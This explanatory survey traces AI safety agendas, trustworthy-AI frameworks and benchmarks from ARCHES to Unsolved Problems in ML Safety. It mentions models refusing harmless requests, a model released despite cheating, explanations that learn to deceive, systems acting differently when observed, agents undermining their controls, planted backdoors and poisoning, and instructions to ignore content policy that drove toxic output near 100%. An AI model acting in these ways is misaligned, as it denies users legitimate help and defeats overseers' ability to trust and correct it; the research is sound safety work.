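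Critch and Krueger limited themselves to human extinction because people can agree on what it is and that it would be bad, which is harder with "global catastrophe". They thought that if extinction came within a century, people would almost certainly have caused it. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the last 100 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of natural extinction in the next century at (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1%. They call this estimate naive, and it is, because people can only make it if humanity has survived.

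Their central concept is prepotent AI. A technology is prepotent if deploying it would

1. transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and
2. do so in a way that people could not stop or reverse, even if everyone alive agreed to try.

Open Philanthropy already used the term "transformative AI" for roughly the first condition. The second makes prepotence dangerous. Neither condition requires superintelligence, just as a virus doesn't need to be smarter than an animal to kill it, only to get past its immune system. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each be enough for prepotence: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself faster than people can respond, and manipulating whole nations.

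Critch and Krueger then argue that prepotent AI would probably kill everyone unless its makers took great care. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore be fatal to us, just as most planets would be. The comparison with planets is the weak point, because it suggests that engineers pick an AI system at random from all possible systems, which they don't. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated work goes into safety, and they give no probability. CHAI's announcement of the agenda, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), goes a little further and describes the threat from prepotence as "arguably inevitable".

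### Counting people and systems

Critch and Krueger sort their research directions by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems they delegate to. One hospital with one triage model is a single/single case. One hospital with several models that affect each other is single/multi. Ten hospitals that share a model but disagree about whom it should admit first are multi/single. Ten hospitals that each have their own models competing for the same ambulances are multi/multi. For each type, Critch and Krueger ask how people can comprehend the systems, instruct them, and control them when comprehension and instruction fail.

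They justify this scheme by arguing that single/single cases don't stay that way. Once somebody builds a powerful system that does what its owner wants, outsiders will demand a share of control, the creators may disagree about how to use it, and they and their competitors will have reasons to make more copies. Safety research that considers only one user and one system could then make matters worse by speeding up the release of systems whose interactions nobody has studied. Their example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which came from the trading algorithms of competing firms. In a more extreme scenario, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people as workers or customers. The companies might be prepotent together even if none is alone, and their pollution or use of resources could make the Earth unlivable.

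People might also manage such problems without new technical work. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They don't predict whether this will happen, but think it wise to prepare for multi/multi problems early. Even so, 12 of the 29 directions are single/single and only four are multi/multi.

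The first direction is transparency and explainability. AI systems fail in ways that people would not expect from each other. In one experiment, researchers could make an 86% accurate image classifier misclassify 68% of the images by changing a single pixel in each. Developers therefore need tools to see how a system works before they release it. Critch and Krueger suggest rewarding systems in training for being understandable, but warn against rewarding explanations for being convincing. One existing method produced fluent explanations of a classifier's decisions, but they did not always match how it had made them. A system that learns to convince people of decisions it has already made also learns to deceive them when those decisions are wrong. Good tools could also do harm by letting engineers build systems too complex for the tools to explain.

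The second direction is calibrating a system's confidence in its own answers and decisions. Critch and Krueger compare an uncalibrated system to a salesman who promises a 99% chance that an investment will double, when only 65% of the investments he previously rated "over 95%" did. A calibrated system could ask for help or shut down when it was unsure. They also hope developers could use such methods to estimate, before release, the probability that a new system is prepotent or misaligned. This second use is much harder because there is no record of prepotent systems to check a forecast against, and one bad error might leave no chance to correct it. Critch and Krueger's other example, a salesman with no record and almost no market research, suggests that developers would have to judge such a forecast by the reasoning behind it.

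In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger wrote that many principles of existential safety have present-day analogues in safety and ethics, and that these could lead to useful collaborations. A method that keeps self-driving cars safe, for example, might help with more powerful systems, though it could give false confidence if it worked only for cars. They also expected that fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of survival once AI systems had enough influence. They said they neglected many non-existential safety and social issues to keep the paper focused, and that this was no judgement of the issues' importance. Amodei and colleagues had given much the same reason for leaving out fairness.

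### Fairness above robustness

In November, Critch (2020) made a stronger case for fairness research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment. He scored ten areas of AI research out of 10 on three measures, and called the scores entirely subjective. "Helpfulness" is how much new work in the area would reduce existential risk, allowing for the ways others might use it. "Educational value" is how much a researcher worried about that risk would learn, and "neglect" is how far technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary.

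| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (theory of decision-making agents) | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 | 6 | 4 |
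| Robustness to distribution shift | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The order follows from Critch's view of how technical research prevents disasters. He thought its main use was to meet "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to be, for example, fair or unlikely to cause extinction. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away. Once researchers have published a partial solution, the demand is harder to dismiss, and lawmakers can more easily turn it into a rule.

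Fairness research was already meeting a demand of this kind. Critch also hoped it would get engineers used to thinking about values that serve a whole society, and would work against concentrations of power. He argued that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. He acknowledged that most fairness researchers were not thinking about existential safety.

Accountability scored higher because Critch hoped that researchers who wanted it for black-box products would start to want it for black-box companies. A drug company needs permission to develop a virus and has to accept outside audits, but in 2020 a technology company could build almost any algorithm in private. Accountability's educational score was low because little technical work existed. Interpretability would help developers avoid misjudging their own systems, and might allow rival countries to verify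 treaties on AI.

He gave robustness and preference learning the lowest scores because companies would pay for both anyway. Products have to work in new conditions, and advertisers want to know what people will click on. He therefore expected progress to bring forward the release of powerful systems and leave less time for treaties. He said the same of alignment research in general, and apologised to anyone on the forum whom this offended. He did see robustness as worth learning about. Suppose people delegate a task to an AI system a million times, and each time has a 99.99994% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance of avoiding it every time is

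0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 55%.

A thousand safe trials say little about whether a system meets that standard, especially if the world changes in the meantime.

### Objections to the ratings

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, disputed the low score for robustness. Critch assumed that companies release a product when it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so research changes only the release date. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 12. At first it might release one with 5 for reliability and 7 for speed. If research then raises reliability to 7, the company can release a product with a speed of only 5, which is slower but safer. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than other qualities that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. But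 companies may not require much reliability. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol while acknowledging that the model cheated, which weakens the case for leaving robustness to commercial pressure.

Christiano also defended alignment research, arguing that if developers can better control what their systems try to do, fewer systems will do things that nobody wants. He added that firms and governments can use the same methods to represent their members. Critch answered that making everyone more powerful does not automatically make a society healthier. He wanted systems that fit into society because outsiders can see that they are beneficial and fair. He now thought the largest share of the danger came from problems other than individual systems with the wrong objective. The two disagreed mainly about the relative size of these risks, which neither had a way to measure.

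Daniel Filan objected that Critch treated demands for accountability as if they were usually good. Established companies can capture their regulator and use the rules to keep out competitors, and voters may support rules on subjects they know little about. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. He still valued the European Union's data protection law because it had started a process that people could improve. He valued fairness research for a similar reason, writing that "when things are more fair, people fight less."

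Two other comments in the thread went unanswered. Rohin Shah pointed out that a demand such as "be fair" is too vague to program directly. Engineers would have to collect examples of fair and unfair behaviour, train the system to prefer the fair kind, and make sure it still did so in new situations. The first two steps are close to preference learning and the third is robustness. The areas with the lowest scores may therefore be necessary for one with a high score, which is a serious problem for a ranking that treats the areas separately.

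Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, questioned whether oversight required any new research. His former employer had to document every step of development, and a regulator could inspect the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could require the same of AI companies without any new algorithms. His argument is convincing for audits of how a company works, but an auditor who wants to know what a large neural network will do still needs something like interpretability.

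By the end of 2020 the agendas covered more subjects than in 2016, and some openly discussed extinction. The ICLR workshop added fairness and privacy and invited researchers on near-term and long-term safety, but its topic list did not mention extinction. ARCHES was almost entirely about extinction. Critch connected fairness to extinction by scoring fairness research on how much it would help humanity survive. On that scale, a method that gave Black patients their proper share of extra care would be credited only for its effects on politics and engineers' habits, not for the care itself.

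## Trustworthy AI frameworks, 2019 to 2026

While ML researchers were writing agendas for one another, governments and standards bodies listed the properties an AI system should have before people rely on it, and called a system with these properties trustworthy. They wrote for the companies and public bodies that build, buy or use AI, so they included fairness and privacy from the start. They wrote little about extinction, the subject of ARCHES.

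### Three lists

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from technology companies, NGOs and universities. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. It set out four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and turned them into seven requirements. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was one of the 52 experts, and two of the centre's researchers advised the group.

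The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019. In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. Neither document is legally binding.

In the table, "named" means a property appears in the title of a requirement, principle or characteristic, and "within" means it appears only in the text under a title.

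| Property | EU experts (2019) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | NIST (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Named | Within | No |
| Validity or accuracy | Within | Within | Named |
| Robustness | Named | Named | Within |
| Safety | Named | Named | Named |
| Security | Within | Named | Named |
| Privacy | Named | Within; named since 2024 | Named |
| Transparency | Named | Named | Named |
| Explainability | Within | Named | Named |
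| Fairness | Named | Named | Named |
| Accountability | Named | Named | Named |
| Well-being of society and the environment | Named | Named | No |
| Machine ethics | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic risk | No | No | No |

The lists agree on most properties, though they group them differently. NIST put validity first. A system is valid if it does what its intended use requires, and the pneumonia model would have failed this requirement. Human oversight has no heading in NIST's list partly because NIST covered the work of organisations separately, under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

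The European guidelines have not been revised since they were published. OECD members revised their principles in May 2024. They moved privacy into the title of the second principle, added passages on misinformation and environmental sustainability, and called for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. As of August 2026 NIST was still revising it, and version 1.0 remained current. The White House didn't mention fairness by name, so the characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed" may survive. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a version of the framework for operators of critical infrastructure.

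### Fairness, from principle to test

A list of properties is useful to an engineer only if somebody can check for them. The European guidelines were supposed to make this possible by moving from the abstract to the concrete, with principles in the first chapter, requirements in the second and an assessment list in the third. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) reported that the list was mainly for developers and deployers, and that the Commission planned to try it out in summer 2019. The expert group published a revised list in July 2020.

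Fairness is a good test case because it appears at every stage. The principle is a just distribution of benefits and costs and freedom from unfair bias. The requirement is "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The questions in the assessment list cover whether developers have chosen a definition of fairness, considered others, and have a way to measure the one they chose. This is the first gap between principle and practice, because the experts left developers to define fairness themselves.

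Suppose a hospital uses a model to select patients for extra care. In group A, 20 of 100 patients need it, and in group B, 10 of 100 do. The model selects exactly those 30 people. One common measure, demographic parity, compares the share selected in each group:

|P(selected | A) − P(selected | B)| = |0.20 − 0.10| = 0.10.

Another, equalised odds, compares error rates. It takes the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the share of needy patients the model selects and one in the share of other patients it selects by mistake. Here both gaps are zero. A developer who chose the first measure would report a problem, and one who chose the second would report none, yet both could answer yes to every question on the list. (Some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so asking for all of them is no solution.)

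In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied both measures to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the models to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared the predictions for groups such as men and women. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 when the test data were balanced between the groups, but less fair when they weren't. Including as few as 16 balanced examples in the prompt made the predictions fairer. The results are precise, but a hospital learns little from them about how the same model would choose patients.

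A fairness test on the hospital's own records could also miss bias. If the records listed costs instead of needs, as in the case Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a model that predicted those costs perfectly would have an equalised-odds gap of zero, because the test compares predictions with the same biased records. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that equal numbers alone do not establish fairness and that the right criterion depends on the task.

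### The bundle as a benchmark

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness, and robustness to hostile inputs, to unfamiliar inputs and to misleading examples in the prompt. Co-author Dan Hendrycks was at the Center for AI Safety, whose main concern is catastrophic risk.

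In the toxicity test, each model wrote 25 continuations of each text opening. An opening counted as producing toxic text if an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 as toxic. The largest GPT-3 model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, produced toxic text for 31% of harmless openings, compared with 1.2% for GPT-3.5 and 0.3% for GPT-4. When the instructions told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to ignore their content policy, their figures rose to 99% and 100%.

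Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but easier to mislead with hostile instructions. They saw this pattern in toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and moral judgement, and suggested that it arose because GPT-4 followed instructions more precisely, including bad ones. If they were right, the failures in all four areas shared a cause. This supports testing the properties together, since four separate teams might have reported four unrelated faults.

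Other results suggest that developers had trained the models against particular words and subjects. Both models kept a secret when told something "in confidence" but could reveal it when told "confidentially". They produced less biased text about drug dealing and terrorism than about leadership and greed.

In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 16 models and more than 30 datasets. They reviewed 600 papers and identified eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They tested only the first six because the last two were too difficult to benchmark. A benchmark scores a model's answers, but accountability depends on who takes responsibility when the model causes harm, which those answers can't determine. The suite doesn't test human oversight or the well-being of society either, so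 only three of the EU experts' seven requirements have a clear counterpart among the tested dimensions: robustness and safety, privacy, and fairness.

The scores varied widely between models. The best model agreed with stereotyped statements 0.5% of the time and the worst nearly 60%. GPT-4, the best at recognising stereotypes, was right only 65% of the time. Proprietary models generally did better than openly available ones, though Meta's open Llama 2 models beat proprietary models on many tasks.

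The rankings often matched those on leaderboards of general ability. Sun and colleagues concluded that trustworthiness and usefulness are closely related. Another possibility is that some tests mostly measure ability, because a model that understands a sentence better is more likely to notice the stereotype in it.

Refusals also complicate the scores because they can raise a model's score under one heading and lower it under another. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of a set of harmless requests, which counted against it. But on moral dilemmas with no clear answer, a refusal counted as correct, and the Llama 2 models did very well by refusing 99.9% of the time. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025), which reuses four dimensions from these suites, notes that refusals lower the score on most measures. It also describes fairness as the robustness of predictions to sensitive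 attributes such as sex or race, which makes fairness a special case of robustness.

### The successors of 2025 and 2026

*From Interpretability to Control* (2026) observes that both suites tested models at one point in time. Developers may also train later models on the published questions. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to solve these problems with TrustGen, a platform that produces new test cases for each evaluation. They found that the best openly available models had caught up with proprietary ones and that the leading models' overall scores were mostly within ten points of each other.

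TrustGen also added a dimension called "advanced AI risk", which both earlier suites lacked. The results suggest that it measures something different from safety, which in these suites usually means avoiding toxic text and refusing harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.38 for safety and 55.70 for advanced AI risk, while QwQ-32B, an open model, scored 88.34 and 90.59. The overall averages deserve less confidence because they include both the fairness and privacy scores, which are identical to two decimal places in the summary table for 16 of the 19 language models. This looks like a copying error.

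Later suites adapted the list to particular uses. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) covers four dimensions for scientific work and found that general-purpose models did better overall than models specialised in science. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) turns NIST's framework into tests for mental health support and found shortcomings common to the 12 models it covered. Two of its eight headings, recognising a crisis and avoiding flattery of the user, aren't in NIST's list. A system can have all seven of NIST's characteristics on paper and still miss a suicidal message if nobody has defined "safe" for that setting.

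Older problems persist in more recent models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a successor to *DecodingTrust* for AI agents, found systematic weaknesses in leading agents and judged existing safeguards insufficient for real-world use. It tested agents under deliberate attack, so the result does not measure how often they fail in ordinary work.

Companies have begun to build similar tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two companies wrote a classification of model risks, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now uses in a public safety index. The index includes both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. This is evidence of uptake outside universities, though NVIDIA and Microsoft sell AI products and have an interest in how people define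 the risks.

### Where catastrophic risk entered

The EU experts discussed "potential longer-term concerns" in 2019, in a short passage near the end of their guidelines. They recommended keeping such concerns in mind because of possible unknown dangers, and noted that many people considered superintelligence unrealistic. NIST's 2023 framework went a little further, advising organisations to safely stop developing or using a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. Neither document explains how to find out whether a system presents such risks.

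On 26 July 2024, NIST released a supplement to the framework covering generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. The supplement lists twelve risks, including that a model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain or use. Invented facts, privacy, environmental damage and harmful bias are also on the list. NIST included only risks for which some evidence already existed, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, such as a system escaping human control.

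NIST returned to loss of control two years later, in autumn 2026, when it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover incidents in training and testing in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them. Recommended steps include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that it is contained before resuming work, and notifying the government. The agencies based the practices on established methods for handling cybersecurity incidents, which deal with detection and containment and have little to do with fairness or transparency.

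The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both kinds of risk in one law. It bans a few practices and divides most of its heavier duties between two categories.

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, and the high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A company that sells a hospital triage system has to manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. These duties resemble the 2019 requirements, which the Act's preamble cites.

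A general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, has systemic risk because of its capabilities and reach. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25. The number of operations is easy to check before release but is only a proxy for what the model can do. Developers may therefore argue that a model above the line is not dangerous, and the Commission may add one below it.

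Developers of models with systemic risk must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, before most of the duties for high-risk uses. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 requires developers who sign it to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

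If the hospital's triage system runs on such a model, the firm that sells the system has to check whether it treats groups of patients fairly, and the laboratory that trained the model has to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Act thus covers nearly all of the broad safety agenda but assigns its parts to different companies, which will run different tests. These duties partly overlap, because the legal definition of systemic risk also includes serious effects on fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination.

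### Goals without an order

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the 52 European experts, criticised the group's guidelines on the day they appeared. He had helped draft a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, members from industry and others insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the final text described such uses as critical concerns. He called the result vague and accused the industry of using ethics debates to delay regulation.

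He objects that a list of good properties rules nothing out. Such a list also gives little help to an engineer who has to trade some of one property for more of another. The experts did tell developers to identify such trade-offs and document how they resolved them, but they didn't say which property should come first.

*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) used four of TrustLLM's dimensions to compare versions of Gemma, a small Google model, after pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters so that it needs less computing power. The overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions. Of the five pruned versions, the one with the highest average (61.41%) had the lowest privacy score (52.70%), so a hospital that relied on the average would pick the version worst suited to patient records. If privacy counted for half of the total and the other three dimensions for a sixth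 each, that version would fall to third place.

*aiXamine* (2026) applies the same idea to larger models. Its authors ran its nine groups of tests in late 2025 on models including the smaller versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, then weighted the results for six settings. The healthcare weighting emphasises invented facts, privacy and safety, while the customer service weighting emphasises fairness and answering legitimate requests. The authors found that different weightings of the same results led to materially different conclusions.

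NIST states that the characteristics of trustworthy AI matter to different degrees in different settings, which is the best reason not to rank them in one order for every use. A hospital and a shop, for example, have good reasons to rank privacy differently. NIST does set one priority, that risks of serious injury or death need the most urgent attention. Metzinger's criticism is stronger on prohibitions, because weighting the characteristics cannot express that a use is unacceptable however well the system performs. The AI Act later prohibited some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it does not address his first red line.

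A checklist also makes omissions visible, but only for properties that somebody put on the list. TrustLLM lists eight dimensions and tests six, so readers can see that transparency and accountability were not measured. Similarly, a company that leaves a question about fairness blank has to explain why. But a company could answer every question under the EU experts' seven requirements without considering whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

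## Unsolved Problems in ML Safety (2021) and its four headings

In September 2021, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google, and John Schulman of OpenAI published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of problems for people who train and test models. It revised and expanded the 2016 agenda, which Steinhardt and Schulman had also worked on. The paper defined ML safety as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, emphasizing long-term risks and rare, severe ones. Without that emphasis, the definition would cover almost everything in the trustworthy AI frameworks.

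The 2016 agenda sorted accidents by where in the design process something went wrong, which left no clear category for attackers or for the institutions that use a system. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted problems by what researchers can do about a hazard, or source of danger: help models withstand it (robustness), help people notice it (monitoring), make the model itself less hazardous (alignment) or make its surroundings safer (systemic safety). Hendrycks later taught an online course under these four headings.

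### Robustness and monitoring

Robustness covers rare events and deliberate attacks. A hospital might train its admissions model on data from ten ordinary winters and then use it during an epidemic, for which the data has no examples. A method that raises the model's average accuracy in ordinary winters may not make it more accurate in an epidemic, so researchers have to study extreme conditions separately.

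Most research on attacks had dealt with changes to an image too small for a person to notice, but real attackers have no reason to stay within that limit. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that defence against unforeseen attacks was a neglected part of a popular subject. To study it, researchers might train an image classifier to resist altered pixels, then report its accuracy under each of several attacks not used in training, such as artificial fog or warped outlines. The defence would count as general only if it held up against all of them.

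In 2020, Critch gave robustness a low score because he expected companies to pay for it anyway. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks gave reasons to doubt that this spending would be enough. Tesla had used petabytes of driving data to make its cars more reliable but had not solved the problem. Even on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, no model at the time was as robust as a person.

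Monitoring begins with anomaly detection. A detector scores each input for how unfamiliar it looks, and the system passes high-scoring inputs to a person or falls back on a cautious default. Researchers usually test detectors by mixing familiar images with unfamiliar ones and calculating the AUC, which here is how often an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one. One criticism Hendrycks lists is "By the time something is going wrong, we are already dead," meaning that a detector may flag a dangerous AI system too late for anyone to stop it.

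Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted a model's outputs to give people an accurate impression of its knowledge. This requires calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and honesty, meaning that it asserts only what it represents internally as true. An honest model can still be wrong, so to test honesty, researchers have to find out what the model represents internally and compare that with its answers.

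The remaining monitoring problems concern a model's hidden functions. A backdoor is a hidden function that an attacker has planted. For example, a facial recognition system might admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers, because a few doctored images or sentences on a public website may end up in the training data. Since many products are built on the same few large models, one backdoor could spread to all of them.

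Hendrycks and colleagues suggested studying backdoors through a contest between attackers and auditors. The attackers might train 200 image classifiers and plant a backdoor in half of them. The auditors would receive all 200 and try to identify the backdoored ones and, ideally, what triggers each backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests would be little use, since a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. After each round, the attackers would study the winning detector and design backdoors to evade it. Researchers could then report what share of the backdoors each detector found and how quickly that share fell as the attackers adapted.

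The researchers in the contest know the right answers because they hid the faults themselves, which is an advantage. Using hand-planted faults is also a weakness, because a behaviour that a model develops by itself may be hidden in a way that no human attacker would choose.

Other hidden functions emerge without an attacker. Larger versions of GPT-3 could do arithmetic, although OpenAI had not specifically trained them to. Users of one image generator found that its pictures improved if they added "generated by Unreal Engine" to the request. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted large research groups to scan new models for potentially harmful abilities, such as writing convincing falsehoods. They also warned that some systems might behave differently when observed. In one experiment, simulated organisms evolved to detect when they were being tested and "play dead". Volkswagen had built cars that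 cut their emissions only during inspections.

### Alignment and the return of fairness

Under the alignment heading, Hendrycks and colleagues first discuss the social problem that the companies that set a system's goals may not pursue the public interest. They then describe four technical difficulties that would remain even if society chose the right goals.

Some goals are hard to specify. A website's designers can measure clicks and viewing time but not users' wellbeing, so they optimise what they can measure. Other goals are hard to pursue even when the system represents them correctly. What pleases people now may make them less happy later, and it takes years to find out whether a system has improved their long-term wellbeing.

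A measurable stand-in for a goal, or proxy, may also stop tracking that goal when a system optimizes for it. In a well-known story, a governor of Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Finally, a system may cause harm that neither it nor its designers were pursuing. This is the problem of side effects raised in 2016, and the suggested remedies include agents that prefer actions they can easily undo.

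A paper on proxies might start by collecting people's ratings of a chatbot's answers and training one network to predict them. The researchers would then train a second network to write answers that the first scores highly, and periodically ask new people to rate those answers. The predicted and actual ratings would probably rise together at first, but later the actual ratings might fall while the predicted ones kept rising. The researchers could measure when this happens and whether a more robust first network delays it. The second network is in effect attacking the first, so progress on robustness would also be progress on alignment.

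The 2021 agenda mentions fairness in two places. In one, near the end, Hendrycks and colleagues list policy, privacy, fairness and ethics as related work on the social consequences of ML. They strongly support this research but leave it out for reasons of scope. The passage cites five works, one of them on fairness. The 2016 agenda had given fairness its own question and six references.

Fairness also appears under alignment, as one of the values a system should learn, along with wellbeing and people getting what they deserve. Fairness researchers usually compare how an existing model treats different groups, whereas value learning researchers try to teach a model what people mean by "fair" so that it can pursue fairness as a goal.

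The algorithm that used health costs as a proxy for health needs shows what each approach can contribute. A researcher on value learning would object to the proxy and look for a better measure of need. But only a comparison of Black and white patients would show which group the error had harmed, and the agenda leaves out that kind of research.

The paper likewise excludes the research community called AI ethics but includes machine ethics, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted agents that would behave morally as well as follow rewards. Hendrycks had already helped build a benchmark of moral judgement. The group also suggested training systems to do moral philosophy, starting with problems from the philosophy olympiad, since people's values change and today's proxies may contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Privacy is not included in a similar way, and comes up under alignment only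 in a list of harms that companies have done in pursuit of profit.

### Systemic safety

The fourth heading was the largest addition to the 2016 list. A well-made model can still do harm if an intruder takes control of the computer it runs on, or if the government that owns it makes a rash decision. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using ML to reduce both dangers and said other problems, such as building tools for auditors, could be added later.

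"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" said that models able to write code might make hacking cheaper, faster and possible for people without special skills, though it called the severity of this risk speculative. Because attackers might gain an advantage over defenders, it recommended working only on clearly defensive techniques, such as detecting intruders or repairing insecure code. One such project would train a model on records of past attacks to predict an intruder's next step. Researchers could score the model's warnings by how early they came, what share of them were right and what share of the attacks they caught.

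The proposal on decision-making drew on the Cold War, when misunderstandings between governments brought the world close to disaster several times even though nuclear weapons worked reliably. ML systems might help leaders by forecasting events or raising questions they had overlooked. Researchers could test a forecasting system by giving it only the information available before a historical turning point and checking whether it predicted what followed. Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that leaders might rely too heavily on such a system, or take greater risks because they had it.

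### Layers of protection and a formula for risk

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that safety needs all four kinds of research because each covers failures that the others miss. A model with the right goals may still fail in an epidemic or under attack. A robust model may have a hidden function, and an intruder may get in through ordinary software. They compared the four to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. If each of four layers independently stopped 90% of hazards, one hazard in 10,000 would get past them all.

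Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connected the headings to a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to plan discharges and scores it by how many beds it frees. The agent proposes 100 unsafe discharges a month. A monitor flags 50 of them, and the staff stop those. A second model checks the other 50 against the patients' records and wrongly approves 10.

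| Factor | In the hospital | Value | Heading that reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Unsafe discharges the agent proposes | 100 | Alignment |
| Exposure | Share that the monitor misses | 50% | Monitoring |
| Vulnerability | Share of those that the second model approves | 20% | Robustness |

The risk is 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 unsafe discharges a month. Halving any one factor would reduce it to 5, and halving all three to 1.25. Systemic safety can reduce any of the factors. A secure network, for example, would stop an intruder from rewriting the agent's instructions or switching off the monitor.

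The arithmetic is reliable only if the engineers measure each factor under the right conditions. Suppose they test the second model on all 100 proposals and find that it approves 20. They would expect 10 to get past both checks. But if both models learned from the same records, they may make the same mistakes, and all 20 could be among the 50 that the monitor misses. Then 20 would get past both checks, twice the estimate. A deceptive agent would make this worse by looking for proposals that fool both models. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the formula notional and say the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact.

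They also give a version that divides the result by people's ability to cope. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, that ability might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This shows why they treat permanent disasters as a special case, but it doesn't help much in choosing between projects because, taken literally, it gives every existential risk the same infinite value, however unlikely the risk is.

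Their measure of reliability is more useful. A system that succeeds with probability p has k "nines" of reliability, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p),

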